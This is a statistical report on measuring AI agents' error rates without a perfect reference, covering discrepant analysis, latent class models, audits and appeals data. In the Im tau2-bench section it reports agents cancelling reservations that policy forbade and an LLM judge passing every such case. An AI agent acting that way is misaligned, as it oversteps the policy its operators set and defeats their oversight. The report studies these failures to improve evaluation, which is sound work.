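| Same 20 bad invoices missed | 59% | 100% | 80% |

In the second row, the figures before and after rechecking are each about 20 points from the truth, in opposite directions. The company would conclude that its agent catches every bad invoice. The defence therefore works best when the new test fails for different reasons from the old one, as a DNA test might when compared with culture, and less well for an agent that learned from its reviewers.

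*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) found that the bias usually makes the new test look better than it is. As expected, scores rise in published studies when the disagreements are rechecked. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, one test's specificity rose from 88.6% to 93.6% and its sensitivity from 93.6% to 94.5%. Some or all of that improvement may be real, but the recheck alone can't show how much.

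Researchers still use the method. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* (2026) compared two tests for respiratory viruses, ran a third on samples where they differed, and used the answer that two of the three gave as the reference. When the first two tests agreed, they already had a majority, so any mistake they shared became the reference answer. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026), a third test supported the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers didn't change any results, because they had run the third test only on disagreements and it could also be wrong.

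### Rechecking some of the agreements

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of agreements as well. The FDA recommends this when a reliable reference standard exists but is too expensive to use on everyone. In the sample of 1,000 cases, the company could recheck all 90 disagreements and a random fifth of the 910 agreements, or 182 cases. On average, it would find 4 shared mistakes among those 182, which it would multiply by five to estimate 20 shared mistakes in all. Adding the 30 mistakes that only the agent made gives 50, for an estimated agent error rate of 5%.

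The weighting is essential because the company deliberately included every disagreement in the recheck, so the agent's errors are overrepresented. The agent is wrong on 34 of the 272 rechecked cases, or 12.5%, which is two and a half times its actual error rate.

The result is also uncertain because it depends heavily on a few shared mistakes. If the company finds 4 shared mistakes in a sample of 182 agreements, the 95% confidence interval for all 910 agreements runs from roughly 8 to 50, which puts the agent's error rate between 4% and 8%. FDA's 2003 draft warned that the required sample may be so large that checking every case would be simpler. But even a small random sample can reveal an error that the agent and the reviewer often share.

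### A human reference for customer-service agents

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) applies several of these precautions to AI agents. The study uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated airline or retail customer and can change database records. Im ran 2,160 of these conversations and scored each with several automated methods. One compares the final database with the benchmark's answer key. Another is a language model that reads the transcript and passes or fails the agent. A third is a simple rule that checks whether the agent changed the database when the task required a change and left it alone otherwise.

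To judge the scoring methods, Im drew 120 conversations for people to label, stratified by domain, the safeguards placed on the agent, and the pattern of agreement and disagreement among the automated methods. Im weighted each conversation by the number it represents, so conversations on which the methods agreed still count in proportion to how common they are, which avoids the main flaw of discrepant analysis.

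Two annotators labelled all 120 conversations independently. They saw the company's policy, the full transcript and the changes to the database, but not the automated verdicts, the answer key or which model had acted. Instead of giving one overall grade, they answered separate questions about the task, the policy and the decision to change data:

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent handle the request correctly? | 84% | 0.69 |
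| Did it comply with the policy? | 74% | 0.31 |
| Was it right to change, or not change, the data? | 75% | 0.48 |

The policy figures come from a second round of labelling. Agreement was 65% in the first round, so the annotators met, clarified that only the final outcome mattered, and labelled the policy question again. Asking separate questions showed that the weakness was mostly in judging policy compliance, which a single grade would have hidden.

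The annotators then met to resolve their remaining disagreements, which covered 80 of the 360 labels. They had to cite evidence and write a justification for each decision, and Im kept the original labels. Im also repeated the analysis using only the labels the annotators had independently agreed on. The main conclusions held, but the ranking of the scoring methods on policy compliance changed, so Im makes no claim about that ranking.

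The human labels showed a serious weakness in the language-model judge. In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent had changed data, for example by cancelling a reservation, when the policory required it to refuse. The judge passed all 11, while the simple rule and the answer key each caught all of them. Asking the judge again would not have helped, because it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice.

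Im did not test a composite of the simple rule and the judge, but the published counts limit how well one could perform. If a company flagged every conversation that either one failed, it would catch all 11 forbidden changes. With the judge reading untruncated transcripts, it would also wrongly flag at most 3 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered fully correct. If the company flagged only conversations that both failed, it would catch at most one of the 11. Flagging when either fails works here because both rarely raise false alarms. Replacing the judge with GPT-5.6 Sol and giving it the policy would ruin the combination, because that judge failed 40 of the 55 correct conversations.

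Im and a colleague labelled the human reference, so they may have interpreted the policy in similar ways. They re-examined only the labels on which they disagreed. This is less harmful than rechecking disagreements with the agent or an automated judge, because the choice of cases doesn't depend on the method under evaluation and so doesn't automatically favour it. But if both annotators overlooked the same policy violation, that decision is still labelled correct in the reference. To estimate how often that happened, someone with independent knowledge of the policy would need to recheck a random sample of the 280 labels on which the annotators agreed.

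## Can both error rates be estimated without knowing the truth?

Rechecking a sample of cases only helps if somebody can find out the right answers. If nobody can, a company can try a *latent class model*, which Dendukuri and colleagues prefer to composite reference standards. The model treats the right answer to each case as hidden, or "latent", and estimates every judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement among the judges. The agent is one of those judges, so no reviewer has to serve as the reference. According to *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014), a review of 64 medical studies, use of these models had increased sharply over the previous decade, especially for infectious diseases.

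### Counting facts and unknowns

As Walter and Irwig described, two judges in one population supply only three independent facts, but there are five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each judge). The judges can produce four combinations of decisions, but the shares of these combinations must add up to 100%, so only three are independent. Many combinations of prevalence and error rates therefore fit the same sample equally well, and collecting more cases doesn't add a fourth fact.

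Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. Adding a population or a judge can supply enough facts to make the error rates identifiable:

| Design | Facts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two judges, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three judges, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four judges, one population | 15 | 9 |

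These counts assume that errors are conditionally independent. If they aren't, the strength of the dependence between each pair of judges is another unknown.

### Two judges in two departments

Hui and Walter proposed the two-population design in 1980. Suppose the agent and a reviewer both judge payments in a company's purchasing and travel departments. Half of the purchasing payments and a fifth of the travel payments are bad, but the company doesn't know this. Each department supplies three facts, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns, which are the two prevalences and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.

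The second department helps because a more accurate judge's hold rate changes more when prevalence changes. Suppose the agent judges 90% of good payments and 90% of bad payments correctly, and a reviewer judges 80% of each correctly. The agent will hold 50% of purchasing payments and 26% of travel payments, a difference of 24 points. The reviewer will hold 50% and 32%, a difference of 18 points. Comparing these differences shows how much better the agent is than the reviewer at telling good payments from bad. How often they agree in each department then determines how accurate each one is.

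This requires the departments to have different prevalences, because otherwise the second department adds no new information. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), a paper on the method's assumptions, lists two more requirements. The judges' errors must be conditionally independent, and each judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both departments.

A company could easily violate the last requirement. Suppose bad travel payments are better disguised, so the agent catches only 70% of them, compared with 90% in purchasing. The equations would then put the agent's sensitivity at 97%, which is higher than its true sensitivity in either department. The agent holds fewer travel payments because it misses more bad ones, but the solution to the equations implies that travel has fewer bad payments and that the agent is very good at catching them. The company would see no sign of a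 problem, because these wrong values reproduce all six facts exactly.

### Three judges in one population

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, solved the equations for three judges. Their solution depends mainly on the *covariance* between each pair, which measures how much more often two judges flag the same case than they would by chance:

covariance = share both flag − (share one flags × share the other flags).

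Suppose an agent and two human reviewers decide 1,000 cases, half of them positive. The agent is right on 90% of positive cases and 90% of negative ones, and each reviewer is right on 80% of both, so every judge flags half of the cases as positive. If their errors are conditionally independent, the agent and either reviewer both flag 37% of cases, so their covariance is 0.37 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12. The two reviewers both flag 34%, so their covariance is 0.09.

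Under conditional independence, judges agree more often than chance only because each of them tends to be right. The covariances therefore contain information about accuracy. The agent agrees with each reviewer more than the reviewers agree with each other, which suggests that it is the best of the three. The *triad formula* turns this into a number:

agent sensitivity = share the agent flags + √[(C₁ × C₂ / C₁₂) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence],

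where C₁ and C₂ are the agent's covariances with the two reviewers and C₁₂ is the reviewers' covariance with each other. At 50% prevalence, this gives

0.5 + √(0.12 × 0.12 / 0.09) = 0.5 + 0.4 = 90%,

which is correct. Exchanging the judges' roles gives 80% for each reviewer, and a similar formula gives their specificities. Nobody has had to look up a single right answer.

The company can also calculate the prevalence by comparing how often all three judges flag the same case with how often each pair does. Pepe and Janes admit they have no intuitive explanation for why this works. The equations have a second solution, in which positive and negative are swapped and every judge is usually wrong. Researchers exclude it by assuming that judges are more likely to flag a positive case than a negative one.

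### Dawid and Skene's method and its Bayesian relative

With more judges there is usually no simple formula, so a computer searches for the error rates that make the observed decisions most likely. In 1979 Dawid and Skene described a way to do this with the *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm. The algorithm starts with rough guesses about the judges' error rates and uses them to calculate the probability that each case is positive. It then uses those probabilities to recalculate the prevalence and the error rates, counting a case with a 70% probability as 0.7 of a positive case. It repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

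In the example above, we would expect all three judges to agree on 580 cases. The other two would outvote the agent on 100 cases and each reviewer on 160. If we start by assuming that the majority is always right, we estimate an error rate of 10% for the agent and 16% for each reviewer. But the two reviewers will sometimes both be wrong, and at these rates an outvoted agent has a 25% chance of being right. Allowing for this raises each reviewer's estimated error rate to 18.7% after one round, and further rounds bring it to the true 20%. The final estimates also give more weight to the agent, the better judge, which has a 36% chance of being right when both reviewers outvote it.

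Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal published a Bayesian version in 1995. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues explain that a Bayesian analysis combines the sample with outside information about the judges' accuracy, such as expert opinion or earlier studies. The analyst expresses this information as a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible level of accuracy. For example, the analyst might conclude from seeded checks that a reviewer's specificity is almost certainly above 90%.

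*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* recommends this approach especially when the data alone can't identify the answer. With a good enough prior, a company can get an estimate from one agent and one reviewer in one department. But the sample supplies only three facts, and the prior has to supply the rest. If the prior is wrong about the reviewer, even a million payments may not correct it. As the earlier invoice example showed, a small mistake about the reviewer can greatly change the estimate for the agent.

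### When the agent shares the reviewers' mistakes

Now suppose that the agent in the three-judge example learned from both reviewers' past decisions and picked up some of each one's bad habits. All three judges are as accurate as before, and the reviewers' errors are still conditionally independent of each other. But the agent and each reviewer are now both wrong on 5% of cases, instead of 2%. This adds 0.03 to the agent's covariance with each reviewer, so the triad formula gives

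0.5 + √(0.15 × 0.15 / 0.09) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 100%.

The agent is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 cases, but the formula makes it perfect. The next table shows one way its errors could be distributed:

| Outvoted judge | Cases | Agent actually wrong | Agent wrong according to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all agree) | 640 | 20 | 0 |
| Agent | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| First reviewer | 160 | 30 | 0 |
| Second reviewer | 160 | 30 | 0 |
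| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

A perfect agent working with two independent reviewers, each right 80% of the time, would produce the same number of cases in every row, so no statistical check on these decisions can distinguish the two situations. If the agent and the reviewers shared even more mistakes, the formula would give the agent an accuracy above 100%, and the company would at least know that an assumption had failed.

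The raw disagreement rate between the agent and either reviewer is 20%, twice the agent's true error rate of 10%. It overstates the error because the agent repeats only a quarter of each reviewer's mistakes. The model's estimate is 0%, which is too low by the same 10 percentage points. A company that used the model to correct the disagreement rate would replace an overly cautious estimate with one that suggests the agent needs no review.

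The result also depends on which judges share mistakes:

| Pairs with an extra covariance of 0.03 | Agent's estimated accuracy | Each reviewer's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% |
| Agent with each reviewer | 100% | 80% |
| The two reviewers only | 85% | 85% |
| All three pairs | 93% | 85% |

If only the reviewers share mistakes, perhaps because the same person trained them, the agent looks worse than it is. The model treats the reviewers' extra agreement as evidence that they are accurate, and the agent's disagreements with them as evidence that the agent is not. In this example, the model would estimate the agent's error rate to be no lower than the reviewers'.

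Hard cases can mislead all the judges at once. In an earlier example, 100 of 1,000 cases were misleading, and the agent and the reviewer each had an error rate of 8.8%. When judges are equally accurate, the formula for disagreement simplifies to

error rate = D/2 + b,

where D is the disagreement rate and b is the shared error. In that example D was 7.7% and b was 4.9%. If we add a second reviewer of the same kind, and half of the cases are positive, a latent class model will put the shared error at only 0.2%, the amount that independence predicts. Its estimate of each judge's error rate will then be 4.0%. The disagreement rate also understates the true 8.8%, but by much less.

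### What happened when the truth was known

Pepe and Janes tested the model on real data for which they had the right answers. Three tests for hearing impairment had each classified the same 666 subjects, and a gold standard showed who was actually impaired. The researchers fitted the model without the gold standard and then compared its estimates with the truth. The error rates in the bottom row follow from their other figures:

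| Model's estimate → true value | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% → 66% | 76% → 63% | 90% → 75% |
| Specificity | 87% → 60% | 87% → 64% | 69% → 46% |
| Error rate | 15% → 37% | 19% → 37% | 20% → 42% |

The model greatly overestimated the accuracy of every test. It also estimated that 54% of the subjects were impaired, when 42% were. For each of the 207 subjects who tested positive on all three tests, it estimated a 99% probability of impairment, but only 63% of them were impaired. The tests tended to make the same mistakes, which increased their agreement and therefore the model's estimates of their accuracy.

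A plain comparison would have been more accurate on these data. If we treat Test 2 as the truth, for example, Test 1 appears to have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 70%. Both figures are too high, but they are closer to the true values than the model's estimates. The same holds for every other pairing of the three tests. In a plain comparison, the reference's mistakes make the other test look worse, which partly offsets how much better that test looks when both make the same mistakes. The model corrects for the reference's mistakes but not for the tendency of the tests to make the same mistakes, so it removes the offset.

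Other evidence favours latent class models. In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) simulated five tests for an infection, four of which could share errors. They found that wrongly assuming conditional independence was much better than wrongly treating one test as perfect. The test they treated as perfect missed about a third of infections. When another test caught one of those infections, it was counted as a false alarm, which made the other tests' specificities appear 10 to 20 points too low. A latent class model is therefore more likely to help when the reference makes many mistakes and the other judges seldom repeat them.

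But in the same simulations, when four tests shared errors among infected people, a model that assumed independence underestimated the specificity of the fifth test, whose errors were independent. The model's 95% intervals for that specificity contained the true value in only about 8% of the simulations. Such a model could also underestimate an agent's accuracy if the reviewers all misread a rule that the agent applies correctly.

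Pepe and Janes also object that a latent class model defines the hidden "truth" only as whatever division of the cases best explains the judges' agreement. If the agent and all the reviewers misread a refund policy in the same way, the model will count the misreading as correct. In their 2005 working paper, they conclude that nobody can endorse the results of such models as scientific. They are milder in the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), where they ask researchers to justify their assumptions about dependence carefully, using a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

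### Whether more judges can reveal shared mistakes

Four judges provide 15 facts, and conditional independence leaves only 9 unknowns. Researchers can use the six spare facts to test that assumption by checking whether the fitted model reproduces all the patterns in the data.

The independence assumption sometimes visibly fails. Keddie and colleagues reanalysed results from five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients at a hospital in Thailand. A model that assumed independence predicted that 49 patients would test positive on all five tests, but 69 did. This surplus of unanimous results suggests that some tests err on the same patients.

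Checks of this kind often fail, though. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, used simulations to show that dependence large enough to matter may go undetected. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, then ran a much larger simulation of 504,000 data sets. Each contained results from four tests, and Tests 1 and 2 shared errors among people with the disease. Depending on the method, the checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of the data sets, but they correctly singled out Tests 1 and 2 only 10% to 12% of the time. They singled out Tests 3 and 4, which shared no errors, 50% to 65% of the time.

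One of their examples shows how this odd result arises. All four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, so without shared errors any two would agree on 82% of people. Shared errors raise the agreement between Tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The model accounts for the increase by treating Tests 1 and 2 as more accurate than they are and Tests 3 and 4 as less accurate. It then predicts that Tests 3 and 4 will agree on only 79% of people. They actually agree on 82%, so they seem to agree suspiciously often. The checks work when Tests 3 and 4 are much more accurate than Tests 1 and 2, but someone who doesn't know the tests' accuracy can't tell whether they are.

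Suppose two AI agents and two human reviewers at a company decide the same cases, and only the agents share mistakes. If all four are about equally accurate, the check may well suggest that the humans share mistakes and the agents don't. The company might then replace a reviewer and keep trusting both agents.

Larger samples can make the estimates more misleading, because the intervals narrow around the wrong value. Across all the simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, the 95% intervals for the sensitivities of Tests 1 and 2 contained the true value about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people per data set, they contained it only about 5% of the time.

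Researchers who know that errors are dependent still have to assume what form the dependence takes. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that different assumptions can produce very different estimates of the error rates, and that the data can rarely show which assumption is right. Across six models in the melioidosis study, the estimated sensitivity of a laboratory culture ranged from 60% to 74%, and the estimated specificity of an antibody test ranged from 88% to 98%.

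Readers can't always check which assumptions a study made or whether they were reasonable. In the 2014 review, 61% of applications relied on conditional independence, and 28% of the studies reported nothing readers could use to verify the model's assumptions or performance.

### Adding dependence to the model

One reply to the critics is to add a term to the model for any two judges suspected of sharing mistakes, and to estimate its strength along with everything else. But each term is another unknown. With three judges, there are already as many unknowns as facts, so even one extra term leaves too few facts to estimate them all. With four judges, allowing every pair to share errors on both positive and negative cases adds 12 unknowns, for a total of 21 against 15 facts. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, faced this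 shortage and developed an algorithm to limit the number of unknowns.

The approach works best when researchers know in advance which judges share errors. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated four situations, three of them based on real tests for HIV, a parasitic disease and childhood tuberculosis. Models that included the right pairs of tests with shared errors did far better than models that assumed independent errors. In the two most complicated situations, some bias remained with 2,000 people even when the model had the right form, but it shrank considerably with 5,000.

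They also tried models for researchers who don't know which pairs share errors. These models include a term for every pair, with a prior that pulls weak terms towards zero. With 2,000 people, the models always found the one dependent pair in the HIV setting, and they found about half of the dependent pairs in the other two settings based on real tests. They estimated accuracy about as well as models that were given the right pairs. In the fourth setting, where tests shared errors among both sick and healthy people, the models found at most 15% of the dependent pairs and often failed to converge.

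Medical researchers can often predict which tests will go wrong together, for example because the tests detect similar antibodies. A company can sometimes do the same with its judges. It may know that the agent learned from one reviewer's decisions, or that two reviewers can't open the supplier database. But it usually can't know in advance how many mistakes the judges will share as a result.

### Adding some known answers

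A more dependable remedy is to find out the truth for some cases. Albert and Dodd found in a later paper, according to a summary from the National Institutes of Health, that if the gold standard is available for even a small percentage of cases, assumptions about dependence barely affect the estimated error rates.

Suppose a reliable auditor checks a random 100 of the apparently perfect agent's 1,000 cases. The model predicts that the auditor will find no agent errors, but on average the sample will contain 10. A single confirmed error would show that the agent isn't perfect and that the model's assumptions need to be re-examined. The audit has to include cases on which all three judges agreed, because 20 of the agent's 100 errors are among them.

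The audit also provides an estimate that needs no model. If the auditor finds 10 errors in 100 cases, the agent's error rate is probably between about 5% and 18%. A model that combines the audited cases with the other 900 can narrow this range, using the audited cases to check its assumptions. But the audit requires a judge who reliably knows the right answer, a requirement the company hoped to avoid.

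### A range instead of a single estimate

If a company can't get any known answers, it can at least show how much its estimate depends on its assumptions. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, October 2026) does this for HoVer-Net, an AI that finds cell nuclei in tissue images. HoVer-Net and five human readers had each decided whether there was a nucleus at 1,144 selected locations on slides from five breast cancer patients.

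Olayinka aimed to estimate how often the AI, HoVer-Net, would agree with a new reader of similar expertise, not how often it was right, so there was no need to decide what the truth was. The readers had worked once without AI suggestions and once with suggestions from a different algorithm. Without suggestions, they agreed with HoVer-Net on 54.7% of decisions. Agreement was 87% where HoVer-Net had found a nucleus but only 19% where it hadn't, so most disagreements were over nuclei that the readers saw and HoVer-Net did not mark.

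Olayinka then estimated agreement with a new reader, without suggestions, in several ways:

| Analysis | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| Model of the readers alone | 52.8% (95% interval: 52.2% to 53.5%) |
| Model in which the AI and the readers find the same nuclei hard to detect | 57.9% (56.7% to 59.1%) |
| Readers-only model, with different amounts of dependence between the AI and the readers | 42.0% to 62.9% |
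| Second model, leaving out one slide at a time | 49.9% to 64.6% |

The estimates range from 42% to about 65%. The low end comes from assuming that the AI and the readers tend to contradict each other more than the readers-only model predicts. The high end comes from leaving out one of the five slides, so it reflects the small number of patients as well as the choice of model. Changing only the assumptions about dependence still moves the estimate by 21 points.

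By comparison, the 95% intervals for the first two models are only one to two points wide, and they don't overlap. Someone who saw only one of these models would think the answer was known quite precisely. But the intervals are calculated as if the model were correct, so they leave out the possibility that it isn't. The wider ranges are limited too, because Olayinka chose the amounts of dependence in advance and did not estimate how likely each one was. The true figure could be nearer the middle of the range or even outside it.

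The difference between the two conditions was much more stable. Raw agreement with HoVer-Net was 54.7% both with and without suggestions, and the estimated difference stayed within about one point of zero for every amount of dependence that Olayinka tried. In about a fifth of the paired decisions, a reader agreed with HoVer-Net under only one condition, but these changes nearly cancelled out, with 515 going one way and 503 the other.

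Olayinka also tested the models on 800 simulated data sets that broke the models' assumptions in eight ways. In seven of the eight, the models estimated the difference between conditions more accurately than the level of agreement in either one. The exception was when the dependence between the AI and the readers changed from one condition to the other. The estimated difference was then off by more than two points, and the models' 95% intervals never contained the true value.

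A company that compares two versions of an agent on the same cases with the same reviewers may therefore be able to trust the estimated difference in error rates more than the estimate for either version. But if it trained the new version on those reviewers' decisions, the new version will probably share more of their mistakes than the old one. The comparison could then show an improvement even if the new version makes just as many errors.

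## How many cases, chosen how, would show that harmful errors are rare?

Even an exact error rate doesn't show how much harm the errors do. An error on an invoice counts once, whether the agent delayed a $50 payment by a day or sent $200,000 to a fraudster. *Risk* takes cost into account. It is the frequency of each kind of error times its average cost, summed over all kinds.

Suppose two agents each decide 1,000 payments, and for simplicity the reviewer is always right. Wrongly holding a good payment costs $20 in staff time and late fees, while paying a bad invoice costs $5,000:

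| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Good payments held | 10 | 58 |
| Bad invoices paid | 10 | 2 |
| Disagreement rate | 2% | 6% |
| Total cost of errors | $50,200 | $11,160 |
| Risk per payment | $50.20 | $11.16 |

Agent A disagrees with the reviewer a third as often as Agent B but carries 4.5 times the risk. The company doesn't need exact costs to choose between them. Agent B wrongly holds 48 more good payments than Agent A but pays 8 fewer bad invoices, so it carries less risk if paying a bad invoice costs more than six times as much as holding a good one.

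If the reviewer can also be wrong, comparing the agent's decisions with the reviewer's may miss the most expensive error. Suppose both would pay the same fraudulent invoice for $500,000. Averaged over 1,000 payments, that mistake adds $500 per payment to the agent's risk, but it adds nothing to the disagreement rate because the agent and reviewer agree. Errors this expensive are usually rare, so a small sample will probably not contain one. A company therefore needs to decide which errors it considers harmful and then work out how large a sample would show that they are rare.

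### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers check 250 cases, the number of patients in one phase of Utah's prescription pilot, and find no harmful errors. If the agent makes harmful errors at a rate r, the probability of finding none is (1 − r)²⁵⁰. This probability falls to 5% when r is about 1.2%, which is therefore the 95% upper limit on the rate. Dividing three by the number of clean cases gives approximately the same limit.

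If the reviewers catch only 80% of harmful errors, the limit rises to about 1.5% (1.2% divided by 0.8). The next table shows how many clean cases a company needs to rule out a given rate:

| Rate to rule out | Reviewers catch every harmful error | They catch 80% | They catch 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | 600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 60,000 |

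At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent that handles a million cases a year would make about 100 harmful errors. If the reviewers find one harmful error, the number of cases needed in the bottom row rises from 30,000 to about 47,000.

The reviewers' catch rate has to be measured on the agent's own mistakes. A reviewer who catches 80% of all bad invoices may catch far fewer of those the agent missed, because the two tend to miss the same ones. If the reviewer misses every bad invoice the agent misses, a clean sample of any size is no evidence that such misses are rare. Habit can also lower the catch rate. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that catch rate, 250 clean cases would leave an upper limit of almost 9% on the rate of harmful errors.

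Most cases in a sample may also give the agent no opportunity to do harm. If 1% of payments are bad, a random sample of 250 will contain two or three bad ones on average. There is an 8% chance that the sample will contain none, in which case an agent that pays everything will show no errors. Even if the sample contains three bad payments and the agent catches all of them, it could still miss up to 63% of bad payments in general.

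A company can use a smaller sample if it knows where harm could occur. Suppose only payments above $50,000 can do serious damage, and they make up 2% of the total. A harmful error rate of 1 in 10,000 overall is then 1 in 200 among the large payments. The company can rule out that rate by checking about 600 large payments and finding no harmful errors, instead of checking 30,000 payments of all sizes. The smaller sample is enough only if errors in small payments are harmless. Many small payments to the same fraudster, for example, could add up to a large loss.

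To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, the company has to choose cases at random within each group and weight each group by its real share of the work. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The researchers grouped a model's answers by the confidence it reported and simulated audits that checked only some answers from each group. The model was often overconfident, but this didn't bias the estimates because they used confidence only to form the groups.

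How they divided the checks among the groups did matter. With 200 checks on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the typical error in the estimate was 4.6 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.5 points when larger groups got more. Most answers were in a few large groups, so giving every group the same number wasted checks on small ones. A company that puts more of its checks on high-stakes cases will learn more about them but may estimate the overall error rate less precisely.

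### When only some cases get checked

Organisations often check the cases that someone has flagged, because those seem most likely to be wrong. In medicine, testing only some patients with the gold standard and ignoring the rest can cause *verification bias*. The payments agent from the start of the report shows how large the bias can be. It held 80 of 100 bad payments and 45 of 900 good ones. Suppose the company investigates all 125 held payments but only a random tenth of the 875 that the agent paid. On average, it will find 2 of the 20 bad payments that the agent let through:

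| | Investigated cases only | After weighting | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad payments caught | 80 of 82 (98%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80% |
| Good payments let through | about 86 of 131 (66%) | 855 of 900 (95%) | 95% |

The agent looks much better at catching bad payments than it is, and much worse at letting good ones through. The company chose at random which payments from the paid group to investigate, so counting each of those ten times corrects both estimates.

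Weighting is harder when the company doesn't control which cases get checked. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found 51 statistical methods for studies in which only some patients had the gold-standard test. They classified most of these partly by whether the choice of patients to test depended only on information the researchers had recorded. Appeals and complaints often depend on unrecorded information too. For example, a patient may appeal because a relative can help with the paperwork, which isn't in the insurer's file.

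### What overturned insurance denials can show

Patients and their families who sued UnitedHealth Group, a large US insurer, derived an error rate from the results of appeals. Their lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a model from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the model to deny patients care it owed them under Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health programme for older people. It also alleges that UnitedHealth knew the model had "a 90% error rate".

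The figure seems to come from a later paragraph, where the plaintiffs allege that appeals reverse over 90% of denials. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, citing data on Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different type of insurance. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the allegations and says the 90% figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. By then the court had dismissed most of the claims and had not certified the case as a class action.

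Even if both numbers were right, they would show very little about denials in general. Out of 100,000 denials, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. The other 99,800 denials could all be right or all be wrong. Choi and colleagues give a formula for the possible range when nobody knows anything about the unchecked cases. If p is the share of cases checked and m is the share of those that turn out to be wrong, the share of all cases that are wrong lies between

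p × m and p × m + (1 − p).

Better data on appeals come from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) and KFF, a health policy research organisation. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers every service for which patients needed the insurer's approval in advance. The last column below applies the formula, assuming that insurers overturned a denial only when it was wrong and upheld it only when it was right:

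| | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the lawsuit | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to 99.98% |
| Nursing facility admissions | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| All advance approvals, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |

The nursing facility figures are strong evidence of a problem. If the assumption holds, insurers wrongly denied at least 17% of the requests they turned down. naviHealth handled half of the admission requests, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials when patients appealed. But naviHealth denied only 14% of the requests it handled, so it wrongly denied at most 14% of them, not 90%. The appeals also don't show how often naviHealth approved a request it should have denied, since patients don't appeal approvals.

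An overturned denial isn't always a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the patient or doctor supplied later. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that insurers may also give in to protect their quality ratings. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower the insurer's rating. Giving in may be easier when few patients appeal. Appeals succeeded for 95% of nursing facility denials, 43% of inpatient rehabilitation denials, and 36% of long-term care hospital denials.

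HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019 at 15 of the largest insurers. After coding experts and physicians reviewed the files, investigators estimated that 13.3% of denials (95% confidence interval: 8.9% to 19.3%) were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, patients appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Applied to KFF's figures, the formula gives a range of about 6% to 98.5%. The estimate from the random sample is near the bottom of that range and about one-sixth of the success rate on appeal.

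In the random sample, the appeals process had corrected few of the mistakes. Within three months, insurers had reversed only about a fifth of their denials of requests that met the coverage rules, or 2.8% of all denials.

The reviewers in this study were still imperfect judges. They saw only the records that insurers sent them. When a case needed a medical opinion, one physician could decide that the denial was right, but three physicians had to agree that it was wrong. This may have made the estimate too low. The 13.3% also covers many services and insurers, so it isn't an estimate of nH Predict's error rate. To estimate that rate, an independent reviewer would need a random sample of decisions based on the model, including approvals.

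### When the agent's work changes

Even a random sample describes only the kind of work the company drew it from. Medical researchers call it *spectrum bias* when a test looks more accurate because the patients in a study were easier to classify than those in ordinary practice. Agents can also look more accurate for this reason, since companies usually try them on simple work first.

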